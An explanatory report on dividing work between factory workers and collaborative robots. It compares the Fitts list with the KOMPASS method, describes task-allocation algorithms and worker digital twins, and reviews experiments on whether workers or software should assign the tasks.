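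However, a designer who gave each part of the job to whichever did it better, person or robot, would have given both parts to the robot. With both, the robot finished fastest and overblended no more than people working by hand. Participants still tended to rate that arrangement below the one in which they steered, apparently mainly because steering gave them a sense of control. Handing over the steering reduced their feeling of autonomy much more than handing over the force did. Mol and colleagues suggest that whoever steers decides where the work happens and how it progresses towards the goal. Fitts's list does not cover this, so the experiment supports the list's division of this job more than it supports the rule of giving each task to whichever does it better.

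The laboratory task was also easier in some ways than workshop work. The robot already had the location of the damage, whereas finding it on a real blade may be the hardest part. Full force was always the fastest way to remove damage, so participants needed little judgement about how hard to press. When the robot steered, the arm held participants rigidly to its path, and a gentler guide might have annoyed them less. The researchers add that their questionnaire on autonomy needs further validation and that the sessions were short. Supervising a robot for a few minutes was fairly popular, but it may not be over an eight-hour shift.

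### How KOMPASS works

Gudela Grote and her colleagues at ETH Zurich developed KOMPASS, a method for dividing tasks in automated work systems, with production in mind (Grote, Ryser and colleagues, 2000). It belongs to the tradition of sociotechnical design, which grew out of studies of British coal mines around 1950. New machinery had disappointed there because managers had reorganised the miners to suit it. They broke up small, multi-skilled crews that shared pay for the total output of three shifts, and formed large groups of specialists with separate pay. When a problem arose between two tasks, the specialists had neither the skills nor the incentive to solve it together.

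Grote and colleagues reject allocating tasks by cost, by what is left over after automation, or by comparing people with machines, because none of these methods deliberately creates a meaningful job. Complementary allocation aims for people and technology to achieve together what neither could achieve alone. For instance, people are good at solving ill-defined problems, but only if they have the competence and the motivation. Job design is therefore part of the technical design, since an operator who never practises will not be much help when a machine develops an unfamiliar problem.

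The method has three levels of analysis. At the work system level, the team checks whether a group can deal with disturbances where they arise. This depends on how independent the group is, whether its members can do each other's jobs, and whether supervisors leave internal decisions to the group. At the individual job level, the team looks for a complete task that includes planning and checking the work as well as carrying it out. Other criteria include variety, communication, chances to learn, and influence over working conditions and time.

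The level of human and machine has four criteria, which all concern whether the person can control the technology.

**Process transparency** means the operator can understand what the machine is doing and predict what it will do next. The measuring station could show her how the bore has drifted over the last fifty parts, so she can see that the tool is wearing down.

**Dynamic coupling** is a person's freedom to choose when, where, how and with how much attention to carry out a step, as Černetič and Blatnik (2005) explain in *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*. If the cobot's tray holds eight castings, the operator has to refill it every twelve minutes. A tray that holds forty gives her an hour between refills, so she can set up the next batch, help a colleague, or stay close to the machine when a new part needs watching.

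**Decision authority** concerns who has the final say over the process. For example, the software could make small tool corrections itself and leave those above a hundredth of a millimetre to the operator. Černetič and Blatnik list access to information as a separate criterion, which makes sense because the operator cannot use her authority well without it.

**Flexibility** means that the division of tasks can change during production. The operator might load a batch of five by hand because teaching the cobot would take longer than doing the work. The designers have to build in this option beforehand.

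A design team goes through four phases. It first organises the project, which for the lathe would mean bringing the operator, a maintenance technician and the production planner together with the engineers. Experts then analyse the existing work, and might discover that the operator recognises a worn tool by its sound. In the third phase, the team examines its own approach to design. An engineer who regards people mainly as a source of error has to say so openly, and the others can argue with this view. Finally, the team turns its conclusions into requirements, such as a tray for forty castings and a display of the drift.

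Grote and colleagues think ready-made ideas about good work can provoke resistance and stifle discussion, so they want the team to work out solutions from its members' own knowledge. They acknowledge that the method itself rests on values, above all the belief that people are capable of self-determination and development. A firm that wants the cheapest possible operator will not share these values.

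There is less evidence on whether KOMPASS improves work. Černetič and Blatnik used an extended version at Iskraemeco, a Slovenian maker of electricity meters, to assess software for ordering about 360 components from suppliers. They gave each criterion a weight from 0 to 2 and a score from 1 to 5, and multiplied the two. They found the most room for improvement in making the division of tasks between people and machines more flexible. The study shows that KOMPASS can produce a specific recommendation. But the final evaluation came from an interview with the staff who developed and maintained the software, and the study did not measure whether any change improved the work.

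### Two answers for the same lathe

For the lathe cell, the two methods could lead to these divisions:

| Task | Fitts comparison | KOMPASS |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the lathe | Cobot | Cobot, but the operator can load small batches by hand |
| Measuring the bore | Station | Station, with the drift visible to the operator |
| Correcting the tool | Software | Software for small corrections, operator for large ones |
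| Ordering the batches | Software | Operator, within the due dates and with a proposal from the software |
| Teaching the cobot a new part | A person | The operator, after training |
| Clearing chips | Operator | Operator |

Both methods divide the heavy repetition and the mess in the same way. They differ most on who should set the order of the batches. Software will probably find the sequence with the least set-up time, so a Fitts list comparison favours it. A KOMPASS team would give the planning to the operator, because it makes her task more complete and gives her a reason to understand the whole day's work. But if her sequence takes 20 minutes longer than the software's, the firm loses about 13 valve bodies a day. She may recover some of them by postponing a batch when she knows the castings are poor, but the firm would have to try both arrangements to find out.

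The list only partly answers who should teach the cobot, because its columns separate people from machines but do not distinguish one person from another. A firm could follow it and still call in an outside programmer for every new part. Elsewhere in the report, Fitts recommends that the best-informed person should normally make a decision and that colleagues should share the workload fairly. Those recommendations, which are missing from the famous list, would bring the result closer to that of KOMPASS.

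KOMPASS has the opposite weakness, since a team could take its preference for human influence too far. For example, the lathe's door should stay locked while the spindle turns, whatever the operator thinks, and Fitts's advice that machines should monitor people is the better guide there. Working through the Fitts list also takes an afternoon, while a KOMPASS project needs several people for much longer, and a small workshop may not have that time to spare for one cobot. A sensible compromise is to draft the division of tasks with the list and then check the operator's job against the KOMPASS criteria before ordering any equipment.

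KOMPASS puts the operator on the design team, but the firm still decides what to build. If a manager replaces the large tray with a small one to save floor space, the operator will have to return to the cell every twelve minutes, and the method gives her no right to refuse the change.

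## An assembly cell where software allocates the tasks

With the Fitts list or KOMPASS, engineers divide the tasks on paper and then build the line around the result. An allocation algorithm calculates the division and can recalculate it while people are working, which robotics researchers call "dynamic" task allocation. This is a form of adaptive allocation, in which the system changes the division by itself, whereas a static allocation stays fixed once work starts. Somebody still has to choose what the software optimizes, and that choice affects the worker's day more than any single assignment.

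### How software divides a job

In an invented example, a worker and a cobot prepare parts for a water pump. An engineer splits the job into tasks small enough for one of them to do alone. Task A is lifting the heavy motor housing onto a fixture, B is pressing seals into a cover, C is screwing a bracket together, and D is plugging in a soft cable. The engineer also records which tasks must wait for others. None of these four has to wait, so the worker and the cobot can work in parallel. In *A Hierarchical Finite State Machine Based Task Allocation Framework* (2022), a person and a robot assembling part of a smoothie machine needed over 30 per cent less time when they worked in parallel than when they took turns.

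The software then filters the tasks by capability. The cobot's gripper cannot handle a soft cable, so D stays with the worker. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) store such knowledge in a list of the objects each task involves, the tasks that must come before it and whether the robot can do it.

Next come the time estimates, which an engineer might take from trial runs or a simulation.

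| Task | Worker | Cobot |
|---|---|---|
| A: lift the housing | 12 s | 20 s |
| B: press in the seals | 10 s | 24 s |
| C: screw the bracket | 16 s | 18 s |
| D: plug in the cable | 8 s | Cannot do it |

The worker is faster at every task, so assigning each task to whichever is faster would leave the cobot idle. But the cobot can still shorten the cycle by doing some tasks while the worker does others, because the cycle ends when both have finished.

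| Division | Worker's time | Cobot's time | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manual | 46 s | None | 46 s |
| Leftover allocation (cobot does A, B and C) | 8 s | 62 s | 62 s |
| Fastest (cobot does C) | 30 s | 18 s | 30 s |
| Cobot does the heavy lift, A | 34 s | 20 s | 34 s |

Automating everything the cobot can do makes the cell slower than having no cobot. Three tasks could go to either the person or the cobot, which gives eight possible divisions, and software can try them all. With 30 such tasks there would be more than a billion, so designers use mathematical optimisation or a search method. A genetic algorithm, for example, repeatedly combines and varies the best divisions found so far. *Digital Model-Driven Genetic Algorithm for Optimizing Layout and Task Allocation* (Cella, Robin and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose a cell's layout and division of tasks together, with a digital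 model that includes the person, before anyone builds the cell.

### The price of four seconds

In the fastest division of tasks, the worker lifts a housing every 30 seconds, or 900 times in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. If she gives task A to the cobot and takes back task C, she lifts none, but the cycle takes 34 seconds and the plant makes about 106 fewer pumps per shift.

Software can take account of strain by adding a penalty to the cycle time. With a penalty of *w* seconds when the worker does the lift, the fastest division of tasks scores 30 + *w* and the division in which the cobot lifts scores 34. The software gives the lift to the cobot when *w* is more than 4. Entering 3 rather than 5 gives the worker 900 lifts a day, though the engineer who enters it may think of it as a technical setting.

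If the worker may change the division of tasks herself, the designer can show or hide how much time her choice adds. Without that figure, she cannot tell that handing over A adds 4 seconds, while handing over A, B and C adds 32. Wendelin (2023), in *Enhancing adaptive task sharing*, found that an existing assistance system gave workers no information about the effects of reassigning a task, and proposed a version that supports the decision. However, a screen that shows only the added seconds puts pressure on her to keep lifting, especially if her supervisor sees it too. Showing the lifts she avoids next to the added seconds would be fairer.

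Schmidbauer (2022) found in *Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots* that the most economical division of tasks also depends on batch size. This is presumably because preparing the cobot takes about as long for 5 pumps as for 500.

### Revising the division during work

Time estimates are never exact, and a plan based on averages can underestimate how long a cycle takes. Suppose a cobot always needs 30 seconds for its share of a job, while the worker needs 25 seconds half the time and 35 the other half. Both average 30 seconds, but the cycle averages 32.5, because the worker has to wait for the cobot whenever she finishes early. In *Stochastic Scheduling for Human-Robot Collaboration in Dynamic Manufacturing Environments*, Lager, Miloradović and colleagues criticise existing allocation models for often assuming fixed times, and use probabilities instead.

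Another remedy is to correct the plan as work proceeds. *A Human-Centered Dynamic Scheduling Architecture for Collaborative Application* (Pupa, Van Dijk and Secchi, 2021) describes two layers of software. One assigns the tasks, considering both job quality and time, and the other reschedules them to match the worker's actual pace. If the worker slows down after lunch, the cobot does not have to follow the morning's schedule.

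### The rule used by Petzoldt and colleagues

*Implementation and Evaluation of Dynamic Task Allocation for Human–Robot Collaboration in Assembly* (Petzoldt, Niermann and colleagues, 2022) describes software that assigns one task at a time, whenever the person or the robot becomes free, instead of following a complete plan. An engineer arranges the tasks as blocks on a screen, without writing code, enters their order and estimated times, and labels each one "human", "robot" or "either". The software then follows three steps.

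1. It checks whether the person or the robot is free.
2. It gives a free agent X the shortest available task that only X can do, meaning the task T with the smallest time t_X(T).
3. If there is no such task, it looks at the available tasks that either could do. It gives X the one with the largest time advantage over the other agent Y, meaning the largest t_Y(T) − t_X(T).

Engineers can also set priorities, for instance to have parts assembled from left to right.

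For the pump, the software first gives the worker D, which only she can do. The cobot has no task of its own, so the software compares its advantages on the shared tasks, which are −8 seconds for A, −14 for B and −2 for C. The cobot gets C, where its disadvantage is smallest. The worker finishes D after 8 seconds and gets B, where her advantage is largest, at 14 seconds. She and the cobot both finish at 18 seconds, leaving only A. If the software checks the worker first, she does A and the cycle takes 30 seconds, the shortest possible time.

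If she is one second late, however, the cobot is free first and gets A. It finishes at 38 seconds, whereas she would have finished at 31. The three steps always give the cobot a task if there is one it can do, even when a short wait would save time. An anonymous reviewer of Petzoldt and colleagues' paper noticed the many intuitive elements in the decision sequence and asked about the algorithm's stability. The rule has this weakness, but it is quick to calculate, and a worker could learn it in a few minutes.

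### What the user study found

Participants assembled a product from plates, blocks and screws. Petzoldt and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the work:

- **Manual:** the person did everything, following instructions on a screen.
- **Intuitive static:** the person assembled the bottom plate and the robot the top plate, in a fixed order. The person's share took longer because the bottom plate also needed screws.
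- **Tuned static:** the researchers balanced the two shares by estimated time, then improved the order of the tasks by trial and error.
- **Dynamic:** the software assigned each task during the work.

The researchers also introduced delays of 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The average assembly times at the two extremes were:

| Mode | One component, no delay | One component, 90 s delay | Three components, no delay | Three components, 90 s delay |
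|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 193 s | 280 s | Not reported | Not reported |
| Intuitive static | Not reported | Not reported | 432 s | 511 s |
| Tuned static | 153 s | 234 s | 453 s | 467 s |
| Dynamic | 152 s | 242 s | 363 s | 448 s |

With one component, dynamic allocation was no faster than the tuned static plan, though both were clearly faster than manual work. With three components, dynamic allocation was the fastest at every delay and took about 10 per cent less time on average than the tuned plan. This makes sense because software that chooses the next task can only help if there are several to choose from. Dynamic allocation also spares engineers the trial and error of tuning a static plan.

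The evidence is limited, though. The published percentages and averages are consistent with a sample of 20 people, with only five at each delay, and times varied widely. With three components and no delay, the standard deviation was 69 seconds for the dynamic mode and 109 for the tuned plan, so the 89-second gap between their averages could be partly due to chance. Four in five participants were under 30. The paper's conclusion that the system adapts well to delays is less well supported than its conclusion about speed, because a 90-second delay added 84 seconds to the dynamic mode's average with three components.

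In the questionnaires, participants were most satisfied with dynamic allocation, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.9 for the tuned plan, and found the teamwork slightly more fluent. But they also gave it the highest workload score, 18.5 out of 100, compared with 17.7 for manual work and 11.3 for the tuned plan, though all three scores are low. Workload was probably higher than under the tuned plan because the rule hands a free person the next task immediately, which removes the short pauses that an imperfect plan leaves.

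Petzoldt tested the approach in several more scenarios for his dissertation, *Dynamische Aufgabenverteilung für die Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration in der Montage* (2025). He again found gains in highly flexible processes, and reported that the division of tasks adapted better to what each worker could do.

### Fatigue, posture and trust

Later systems use much more information about the worker. Many start from REBA and RULA, which ergonomists use to score the risk in a posture. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes software that favours the robot when the worker's REBA score passes a safe threshold. Another system estimates the worker's energy use from her movements, moves tasks to the robot when she tires, and returns them once she has recovered. Others measure muscle signals, heart activity or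 brain waves.

A slightly awkward position can do harm if somebody holds it all day, which a single posture score doesn't capture. Merlo, Fusaro and Lorenzini, in *An ergonomic role allocation framework for dynamic human–robot collaborative tasks*, therefore use an index called Kinematic Wear, which builds up according to how bad a posture is and how long somebody holds it. In their experiment, the software kept high-risk actions away from people, and participants reported less fatigue and frustration. Calzavara, Faccio and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving productivity and operator well-being*, similarly weigh the operator's energy use against cycle time.

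Some models also fit the plan to the individual worker. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) mentions one that allocates rest by age, body weight and gender. Such a model can easily misjudge how much rest a fit 58-year-old needs. Using personal traits to allocate tasks may also put the software in the AI Act's high-risk class.

Software can also estimate how far to trust each agent with a task. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) defines trust as the estimated probability that the agent will succeed. For each skill, the software estimates that the agent's ability lies between *l* and *u* on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares this range with the level *r* that the task requires. Trust is 1 if *r* is below the range, 0 if it is above, and (*u* − *r*) / (*u* − *l*) if it is within the range.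 The software multiplies the values for all the skills the task needs to get the trust for the whole task.

Suppose the software estimates that a worker's precision is between 0.4 and 0.8, and a task requires 0.5. Trust in her precision is the share of that range above 0.5, which is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. If trust in her strength is 0.8, multiplying the two gives an overall trust of 0.6. The software combines this figure with the reward for success and the cost of using each agent, and gives the task to the agent with the higher expected return. After each success or failure, it adjusts the range.

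Under this method, if a worker made two mistakes in her first hour, the software would send her fewer difficult tasks, so she would have fewer chances to correct its estimate of her or to improve. Occasionally giving her a difficult task, even if that lowered the software's expected reward, would reduce the problem. Ali and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where it earned a higher total reward than the alternatives they tried. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models the opposite relationship, in which a worker's trust in the robot rises and falls with the robot's performance and affects how willing she is to work with it.

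### Letting the worker act first

In Merlo and colleagues (2026), the person can do any task, and the software allocates tasks only to the robot. Each task has a score, and the robot takes the one with the lowest score above zero. The score is the product of several factors, so any factor of zero rules the task out, for example because it is finished or the person is using the part. A language model sets one factor from the person's spoken requests, to 0.01 if she wants the robot to do the task and to 100 if she wants to do it herself. The score also depends on distance, so the robot tends to fetch what is far from her.

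If a camera shows that she has put a part in the wrong place, the software gives the correction a factor of 0.001 and sends the robot to make it. Even if she had asked to do that task herself, the two factors would multiply to 0.1, so the correction would still come before a neutral task at the same distance, which has a factor of 1. A robot that corrects people without asking may suit a simple puzzle, but in a factory the apparent mistake could be a deliberate response to a faulty part.

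Fourteen students and staff of the Italian Institute of Technology assembled a puzzle with the robot under this arrangement, and again with software assigning pieces to both. They finished sooner and felt less frustrated when they could choose their own pieces. The time difference is partly due to the design, because the robot set the pace when software assigned the pieces. An experimenter recorded what the participants had done because the cameras could not track so many pieces quickly enough.

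The software assigned pieces by only two criteria, distance and the order of assembly, but fewer than a third of the participants identified them. This may be the study's most useful finding for factories, because an operator who cannot tell why she got a task will find it hard to judge when to override the software.

### Digital twins of workers

A digital twin is a virtual model of a machine or process that receives continuous data from the real one. A worker's digital twin models a person in the same way, and might combine data on her posture, fatigue and skills with data on the robot's state. In the pump cell, it could predict that she will reach her strain limit in twenty minutes and reassign the lifting task to the cobot before then.

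*Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* (Khan, Tumrani and colleagues, 2026) sets six conditions for calling such a system human-centric. It must represent an individual worker, connect her data with the machines and tasks around her, and use the data in decisions and check their effects. It must also benefit her in at least one measurable way, give her authority over important decisions and over her data, and operate safely when its information is poor. The paper draws these conditions from the literature, and nobody has yet validated them as a standard.

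Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, found no published system validated in a factory that connects live data about workers to scheduling or task allocation and also takes workers' feedback into account. Their survey covers only published research, so a company may have such a system without having published it.

Parts of the idea have been tried in real workplaces. Pereira and colleagues describe a study that used sensors to predict fatigue in 43 workers at an operating factory, although the predictions became much worse when the researchers applied a model to a different demographic group. The system displayed fatigue but did not change anyone's tasks. In another project, engineers analysed recorded video of one operator and gave the riskiest tasks to cobots, which reduced ergonomic stress by 13 per cent. This redesign was permanent, so it could not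 respond when a worker was tired. *Dynamic Task Allocation based on Individual Abilities* (Heinz-Jakobs, Büttner and colleagues, 2021) reports on building and operating an assembly line for people with and without disabilities, where tasks are allocated according to each person's abilities.

### Protecting workers or driving them

Data used to protect a worker can also be used to get more work out of her. This can happen without any manager intending it, because of how engineers set the software's goal. A common goal is to maximise productivity while keeping stress or fatigue below a limit. That goal doesn't reward keeping them far below the limit, so a limit meant to protect the worker becomes a target.

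Suppose each housing the pump worker lifts adds one point to her strain score, and each cycle without a lift takes two points off. Work goes fastest when she does the lifting, so the software assigns it to her until she reaches the strain limit, then gives her just enough rest to continue. From then on, she lifts in two cycles out of three. A colleague who recovers half as fast lifts in only one cycle out of two. The fitter worker does more heavy work for the same pay, and her faster recovery doesn't leave her any less tired.

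Doing without the data is also risky. Pereira and colleagues point out that ordinary scheduling models treat everyone as equally capable all day, so an exhausted worker gets the same load as a fresh one. They also cite researchers who warn that the gains from ignoring strain are largely "phantom profits", because errors and absences soon cancel them. This gives firms a reason not to overload workers, but the reason is weak where they can easily replace exhausted workers.

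The proposed safeguards are mostly rights for workers. Khan and colleagues want workers to be able to understand, correct, question, reject or override important decisions, and they want rules on privacy, consent and access to data. Pereira and colleagues propose consulting workers before deployment and letting them override a change before it takes effect. They also propose field trials to test whether these measures protect workers' autonomy.

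These rights would help, but each has a weakness. Consent means little if a worker could lose her job for refusing to wear a sensor. She may not dare to override an assignment if her supervisor can see how many seconds she lost by doing so. And a system can meet Khan and colleagues' condition of one measurable benefit by reducing back strain, even if it also increases the pace of work.

Reversing the software's goal would be more effective. The plant could agree a 34-second cycle with its workers and have the software minimise strain within that time, instead of minimising time within a strain limit. The cobot in the pump cell would then do the lift in every cycle, however quickly the worker recovered. The plant could also keep strain scores out of performance reviews and delete individual records after each shift. German works councils could use their rights over monitoring technology to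 demand such terms. Deleting the records would make injuries that develop slowly harder to detect, so an occupational doctor might need to keep some of them without giving managers access.

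## Experiments on whether worker or robot should assign tasks

In a robot cell, either software or the worker can assign the tasks. Researchers have compared the two arrangements by measuring speed, workload and satisfaction, with conflicting results. People in the best-known experiment were happiest when the robot assigned the tasks, but most of the factory employees in a later experiment wanted to make the assignments themselves.

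### A robot that planned for the team

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, recruited 24 people aged 20 to 42 around a university campus. Each participant worked with a mobile robot and a human assistant to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and check each kit before building it, which made 16 tasks. The robot could only fetch, while the two people could fetch or build, so there were nearly 1.7 million ways to divide the tasks.

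Every participant tried three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose only their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot set the order of the tasks in all three. The researchers told participants to keep planning and assembly times as short as possible.

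| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

The robot saved almost six minutes compared with the participant, but more than four-fifths of that saving came from faster planning. Participants had to write their plan on blank paper, using a list of how long each team member needed for each task, and they did this only once. A factory could reuse a plan many times. Spread over ten rounds, the participant's planning would take about half a minute per round, and most of the robot's remaining advantage would come from its 11 per cent faster assembly.

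Participants also gave themselves 11 to 12 per cent more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and colleagues link this to the "planning fallacy", in which people underestimate how long a job will take them and overestimate how long it will take others.

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned everything, and least willing when they had to assign everything themselves. The researchers had expected them to like the shared arrangement best. One participant called planning for three "a headache". Another found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers, and some suggested that the robot should assign the tasks but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

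In a second experiment, the robot was replaced by a human co-leader, who pretended to plan with pen and paper while the same software produced the plan. Average planning time again fell, from 220 seconds to 30, but this time participants were not clearly more willing to work with the co-leader again. Who assigned the tasks affected only their ratings of the team's performance and speed.

This complicates the usual conclusion that people like to hand over control. The robot in the first experiment took two minutes to fetch a kit, longer than most people would, and could not build anything. Planning was probably the most useful thing it did. The high ratings may therefore reflect how useful the robot seemed as well as any wish to receive instructions.

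### Factory workers who wanted to choose

Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues doubted that students could represent people who might work beside a cobot, so for *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* they recruited 25 employees of Tele Haase, an Austrian maker of electronic devices. The employees were 18 to 59 years old and had been with the firm for six years on average. Of the 25, 22 worked in production, and none had worked with a cobot of this kind before.

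Each employee assembled a device with the cobot under two arrangements. The job had 18 tasks, 13 of which either the employee or the cobot could do. In the first arrangement, a leftover allocation, the cobot did every task it could and the employee did the remaining four. In the second, the employee assigned each of the 13 tasks before starting by dragging it to "human" or "robot" on a screen. The researchers tested five hypotheses about the second arrangement.

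| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers prefer to assign the tasks themselves | Supported: 18 of 25 did |
| They feel more control and competence | Supported for both |
| The cobot seems more human-like and more intelligent | More human-like, but no more intelligent |
| Their workload is higher | Not supported overall, though physical demand rose |
| They keep tasks such as inspecting, confirming and comparing | Largely supported: the six tasks they kept most often were all checks |

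If all 25 had chosen by tossing a coin, a majority this large would occur about once in 23 times, so the preference is probably real. Employees were more satisfied with the division of tasks when they assigned the tasks themselves, but no more satisfied with the work or its result. They rated the collaboration with the cobot better when the system assigned the tasks. They also made five errors that needed an intervention when they assigned the tasks, compared with one when the system did.

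The result on checking tasks is striking because the researchers had told everyone that the cobot could do them too. Employees' favourite task was comparing the circuit board with the order list, and putting the cover on the case was among their least favourite. But they agreed only weakly on the full ranking, and four of them gave the cobot every task it could do, so no fixed division of tasks would have suited all 25.

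The main weakness of the experiment is that letting employees assign the tasks changed their work as well as giving them a choice. Most ended up with more tasks, and more interesting ones, than the four the system had left them. Some may have preferred assigning the tasks because of the work they got rather than the choice. A fixed plan that gave people the checks and the cobot the handling might have been nearly as popular. Schmidbauer and colleagues also set no target for speed or quality and did not measure how long the assembly took, so nobody knows what the employees' choices would have cost the firm.

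### Imagined choices and real ones

In *The best task allocation process is to decide on one's own*, Tausch and Kluge (2020) separated choice from performance by having participants imagine the work instead of doing it. In their online experiment, 151 people, more than half of them students, imagined making lollipops with a robot. The job had eight steps, and the robot could do all but one. The robot divided the steps for one group, management divided them for another, and the third group chose for themselves.

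The people who chose the division of tasks were more satisfied with it and with the decision process. They also reported more autonomy and were more likely to see the job as a whole piece of work. At the end, everyone learned that the day's output was 10,000 lollipops, and those who had chosen were more satisfied with that figure too.

Satisfaction did not differ between people whose tasks were assigned by the robot and those whose tasks were assigned by management. This is a weak finding, because about 40 per cent of the people in the robot group thought the company had decided. In both groups, people were more satisfied if they trusted whoever decided and considered the criteria appropriate. A firm that keeps the decision for itself or its software can therefore probably reduce discontent by explaining the criteria.

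These participants chose with a few clicks and never faced the consequences of a bad choice. A laboratory experiment with real work had a less positive result. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 people make goods with a robot under three conditions: a support system decided the division of tasks, the system proposed a division that the participant could revise, or the participant decided alone.

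Participants who decided alone had more autonomy and more control over the process, but the work took more mental effort. Satisfaction with the process appeared lowest when participants had no influence. They preferred deciding for themselves or being able to revise the system's proposal. Their satisfaction with arrangements that involved the system depended on how much they trusted it.

### Who leads, and how fast

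Workers can have a say in their work even if the division of tasks never changes. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023), 20 people each worked with a two-armed cobot to fill a board with two rows of six slots. The person filled one row with coloured tiles and the cobot filled the other, and opposite tiles had to match. Before placing a tile, the person counted the letters T on its back, to simulate the mental part of assembly work.

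When the person led, they chose which slot to fill next and the cobot followed. When the cobot led, it chose the slot and colour, and the person had to match them. At the cobot's fast pace, it worked one tile ahead, so the person never had to wait. At its slow pace, it waited for the person to finish before placing its next tile, which gave the person a short break each time. The cobot's arms moved at the same speed throughout, and each board had a fixed time of 90 seconds.

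| Who led | Time per tile | Workload compared with the fast cobot |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.8 s | Lower mental, physical and time demands, effort and frustration |
| Cobot, fast | 7.5 s | |
| Cobot, slow | 8.5 s | Lower mental and time demands |

Participants worked faster and reported a lower workload when they led, even though they had to make an extra decision for every tile. That decision was small and may have spared them a harder task, because participants who followed the cobot had to watch which tile it placed and where, while those who led could ignore it. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore changed how much watching the job required as well as who was in charge. Participants also reported less physical demand when they led, although the physical work was the same, so some of the lower scores may come from a generally better impression of leading.

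The slow cobot's short pauses added a second to each tile but reduced workers' mental demand and time pressure, which is a reason not to eliminate all waiting. Every board had a fixed 90 seconds, so the pauses did not delay the next one. On a line without such slack, they would reduce output.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

The software in the pump cell is *adaptive* because it changes the division of tasks itself. Automation is *adaptable* if the worker changes the division, for instance by assigning the heavy lift to the cobot. Schmidbauer and colleagues call their arrangement "adaptive task sharing", but it is adaptable in this sense because the worker makes the changes.

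Adaptive automation does not interrupt the worker, who might be too busy to notice that a change would help. Adaptable automation lets the worker reassign tasks for reasons that no sensor detects, such as a sore wrist or a wish to practise a difficult task. A 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation.

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) compared adaptive and adaptable automation with a static arrangement. The experiment varied the robot's speed, not the division of tasks, so it is only indirect evidence on who should assign tasks. Twenty-seven people each assembled four gearboxes with a robot arm. In the adaptive group, the robot slowed as the person came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres. The adaptable group could choose between three speeds with buttons, and the static group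 had a constant medium speed.

| | Static | Adaptive | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Average cycle time | 446 s | 320 s | 381 s |
| Flow (absorption in the work) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Task demands | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The adaptive group was fastest and most absorbed in the work. But the paper calls the speed comparison somewhat "unfair", because the static robot was limited to 65 per cent of its maximum speed and the other two could run faster. With only six people in the adaptive group, the differences in experience are also uncertain. The three groups were about equally satisfied with the collaboration.

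The adaptable group reported more autonomy than the static group, but also higher demands. The gap in demands was widest for the first gearbox (3.1 against 2.0) and had shrunk by the fourth (1.7 against 1.4), so having a choice seems to be most demanding while it is new. People changed the speed only about once on average, and most soon raised it from medium to full.

### Why the results conflict

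Four of the experiments differ in how hard the choice was and whether speed mattered.

| Experiment | What the person could decide | Time goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gombolay and colleagues | Who did each of 16 tasks in a team of three | As fast as possible | More satisfied when the robot decided |
| Schmidbauer and colleagues | Who did each of 13 tasks, person or cobot | None | Most preferred to decide |
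| Tausch and Kluge | Who did each of seven imagined steps | None | More satisfied when they decided |
| van Dijk and colleagues | Which slot to fill next | Fixed 90 seconds per board | Lower workload when they decided |

**Students and workers.** Schmidbauer and colleagues suspect that students can imagine an assembly job only in the abstract, whereas workers care about their own workplace. Gombolay and colleagues likewise warn that robots did not threaten their participants' livelihoods. Yet the mostly student sample in the lollipop experiment also preferred to choose, so being a student cannot be the whole explanation. Experience may still matter. Four Tele Haase employees did not want a robot to assign tasks because it had no experience of production, an objection few students could judge. A proper comparison would need to give students and workers the same job.

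The participants who gave up control had been told to hurry, and their robot planned ten times as fast as they did. Van Dijk and colleagues also attribute the conflicting results to efficiency, noting that the robot's initiative clearly improved performance in the experiments favouring automation. In their own experiment and the lollipop experiment, output did not depend on who decided.

Behaviour in other settings fits this explanation. *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of household robots in which people said they preferred to keep control but leaned towards an autonomous robot when it carried biscuits from the kitchen, apparently because that saved them effort. Letting the robot lead does not always save time, though. In a warehouse study cited in the same paper, people picked orders more productively when they led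 and more accurately when they followed the robot.

Speed cannot fully account for the robot's popularity. In the second Lego experiment, the human co-leader's plan also saved time, but it did not clearly make people more eager to work with the co-leader.

All the experiments were brief, which limits how far their results apply to a permanent job. The Lego experiment lasted 90 minutes for each participant, and nobody practised planning. With a week's practice, people might have planned much faster and resented it less. The falling demands in the gearbox experiment also suggest this. But session length does not explain why the experiments disagree, because those in which people preferred to choose were also brief.

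The effort of assigning tasks varied between experiments. Dividing 16 tasks among three team members on blank paper is hard and took participants about five minutes. Dragging 13 tasks across a screen is easier, particularly without a deadline, and the Tele Haase employees did not report a higher mental workload. Picking the next slot on a board takes almost no thought. Munzer and colleagues found in 2017 that people preferred a robot with some initiative to one that needed an instruction for every action, which also makes sense if giving instructions is tiring.

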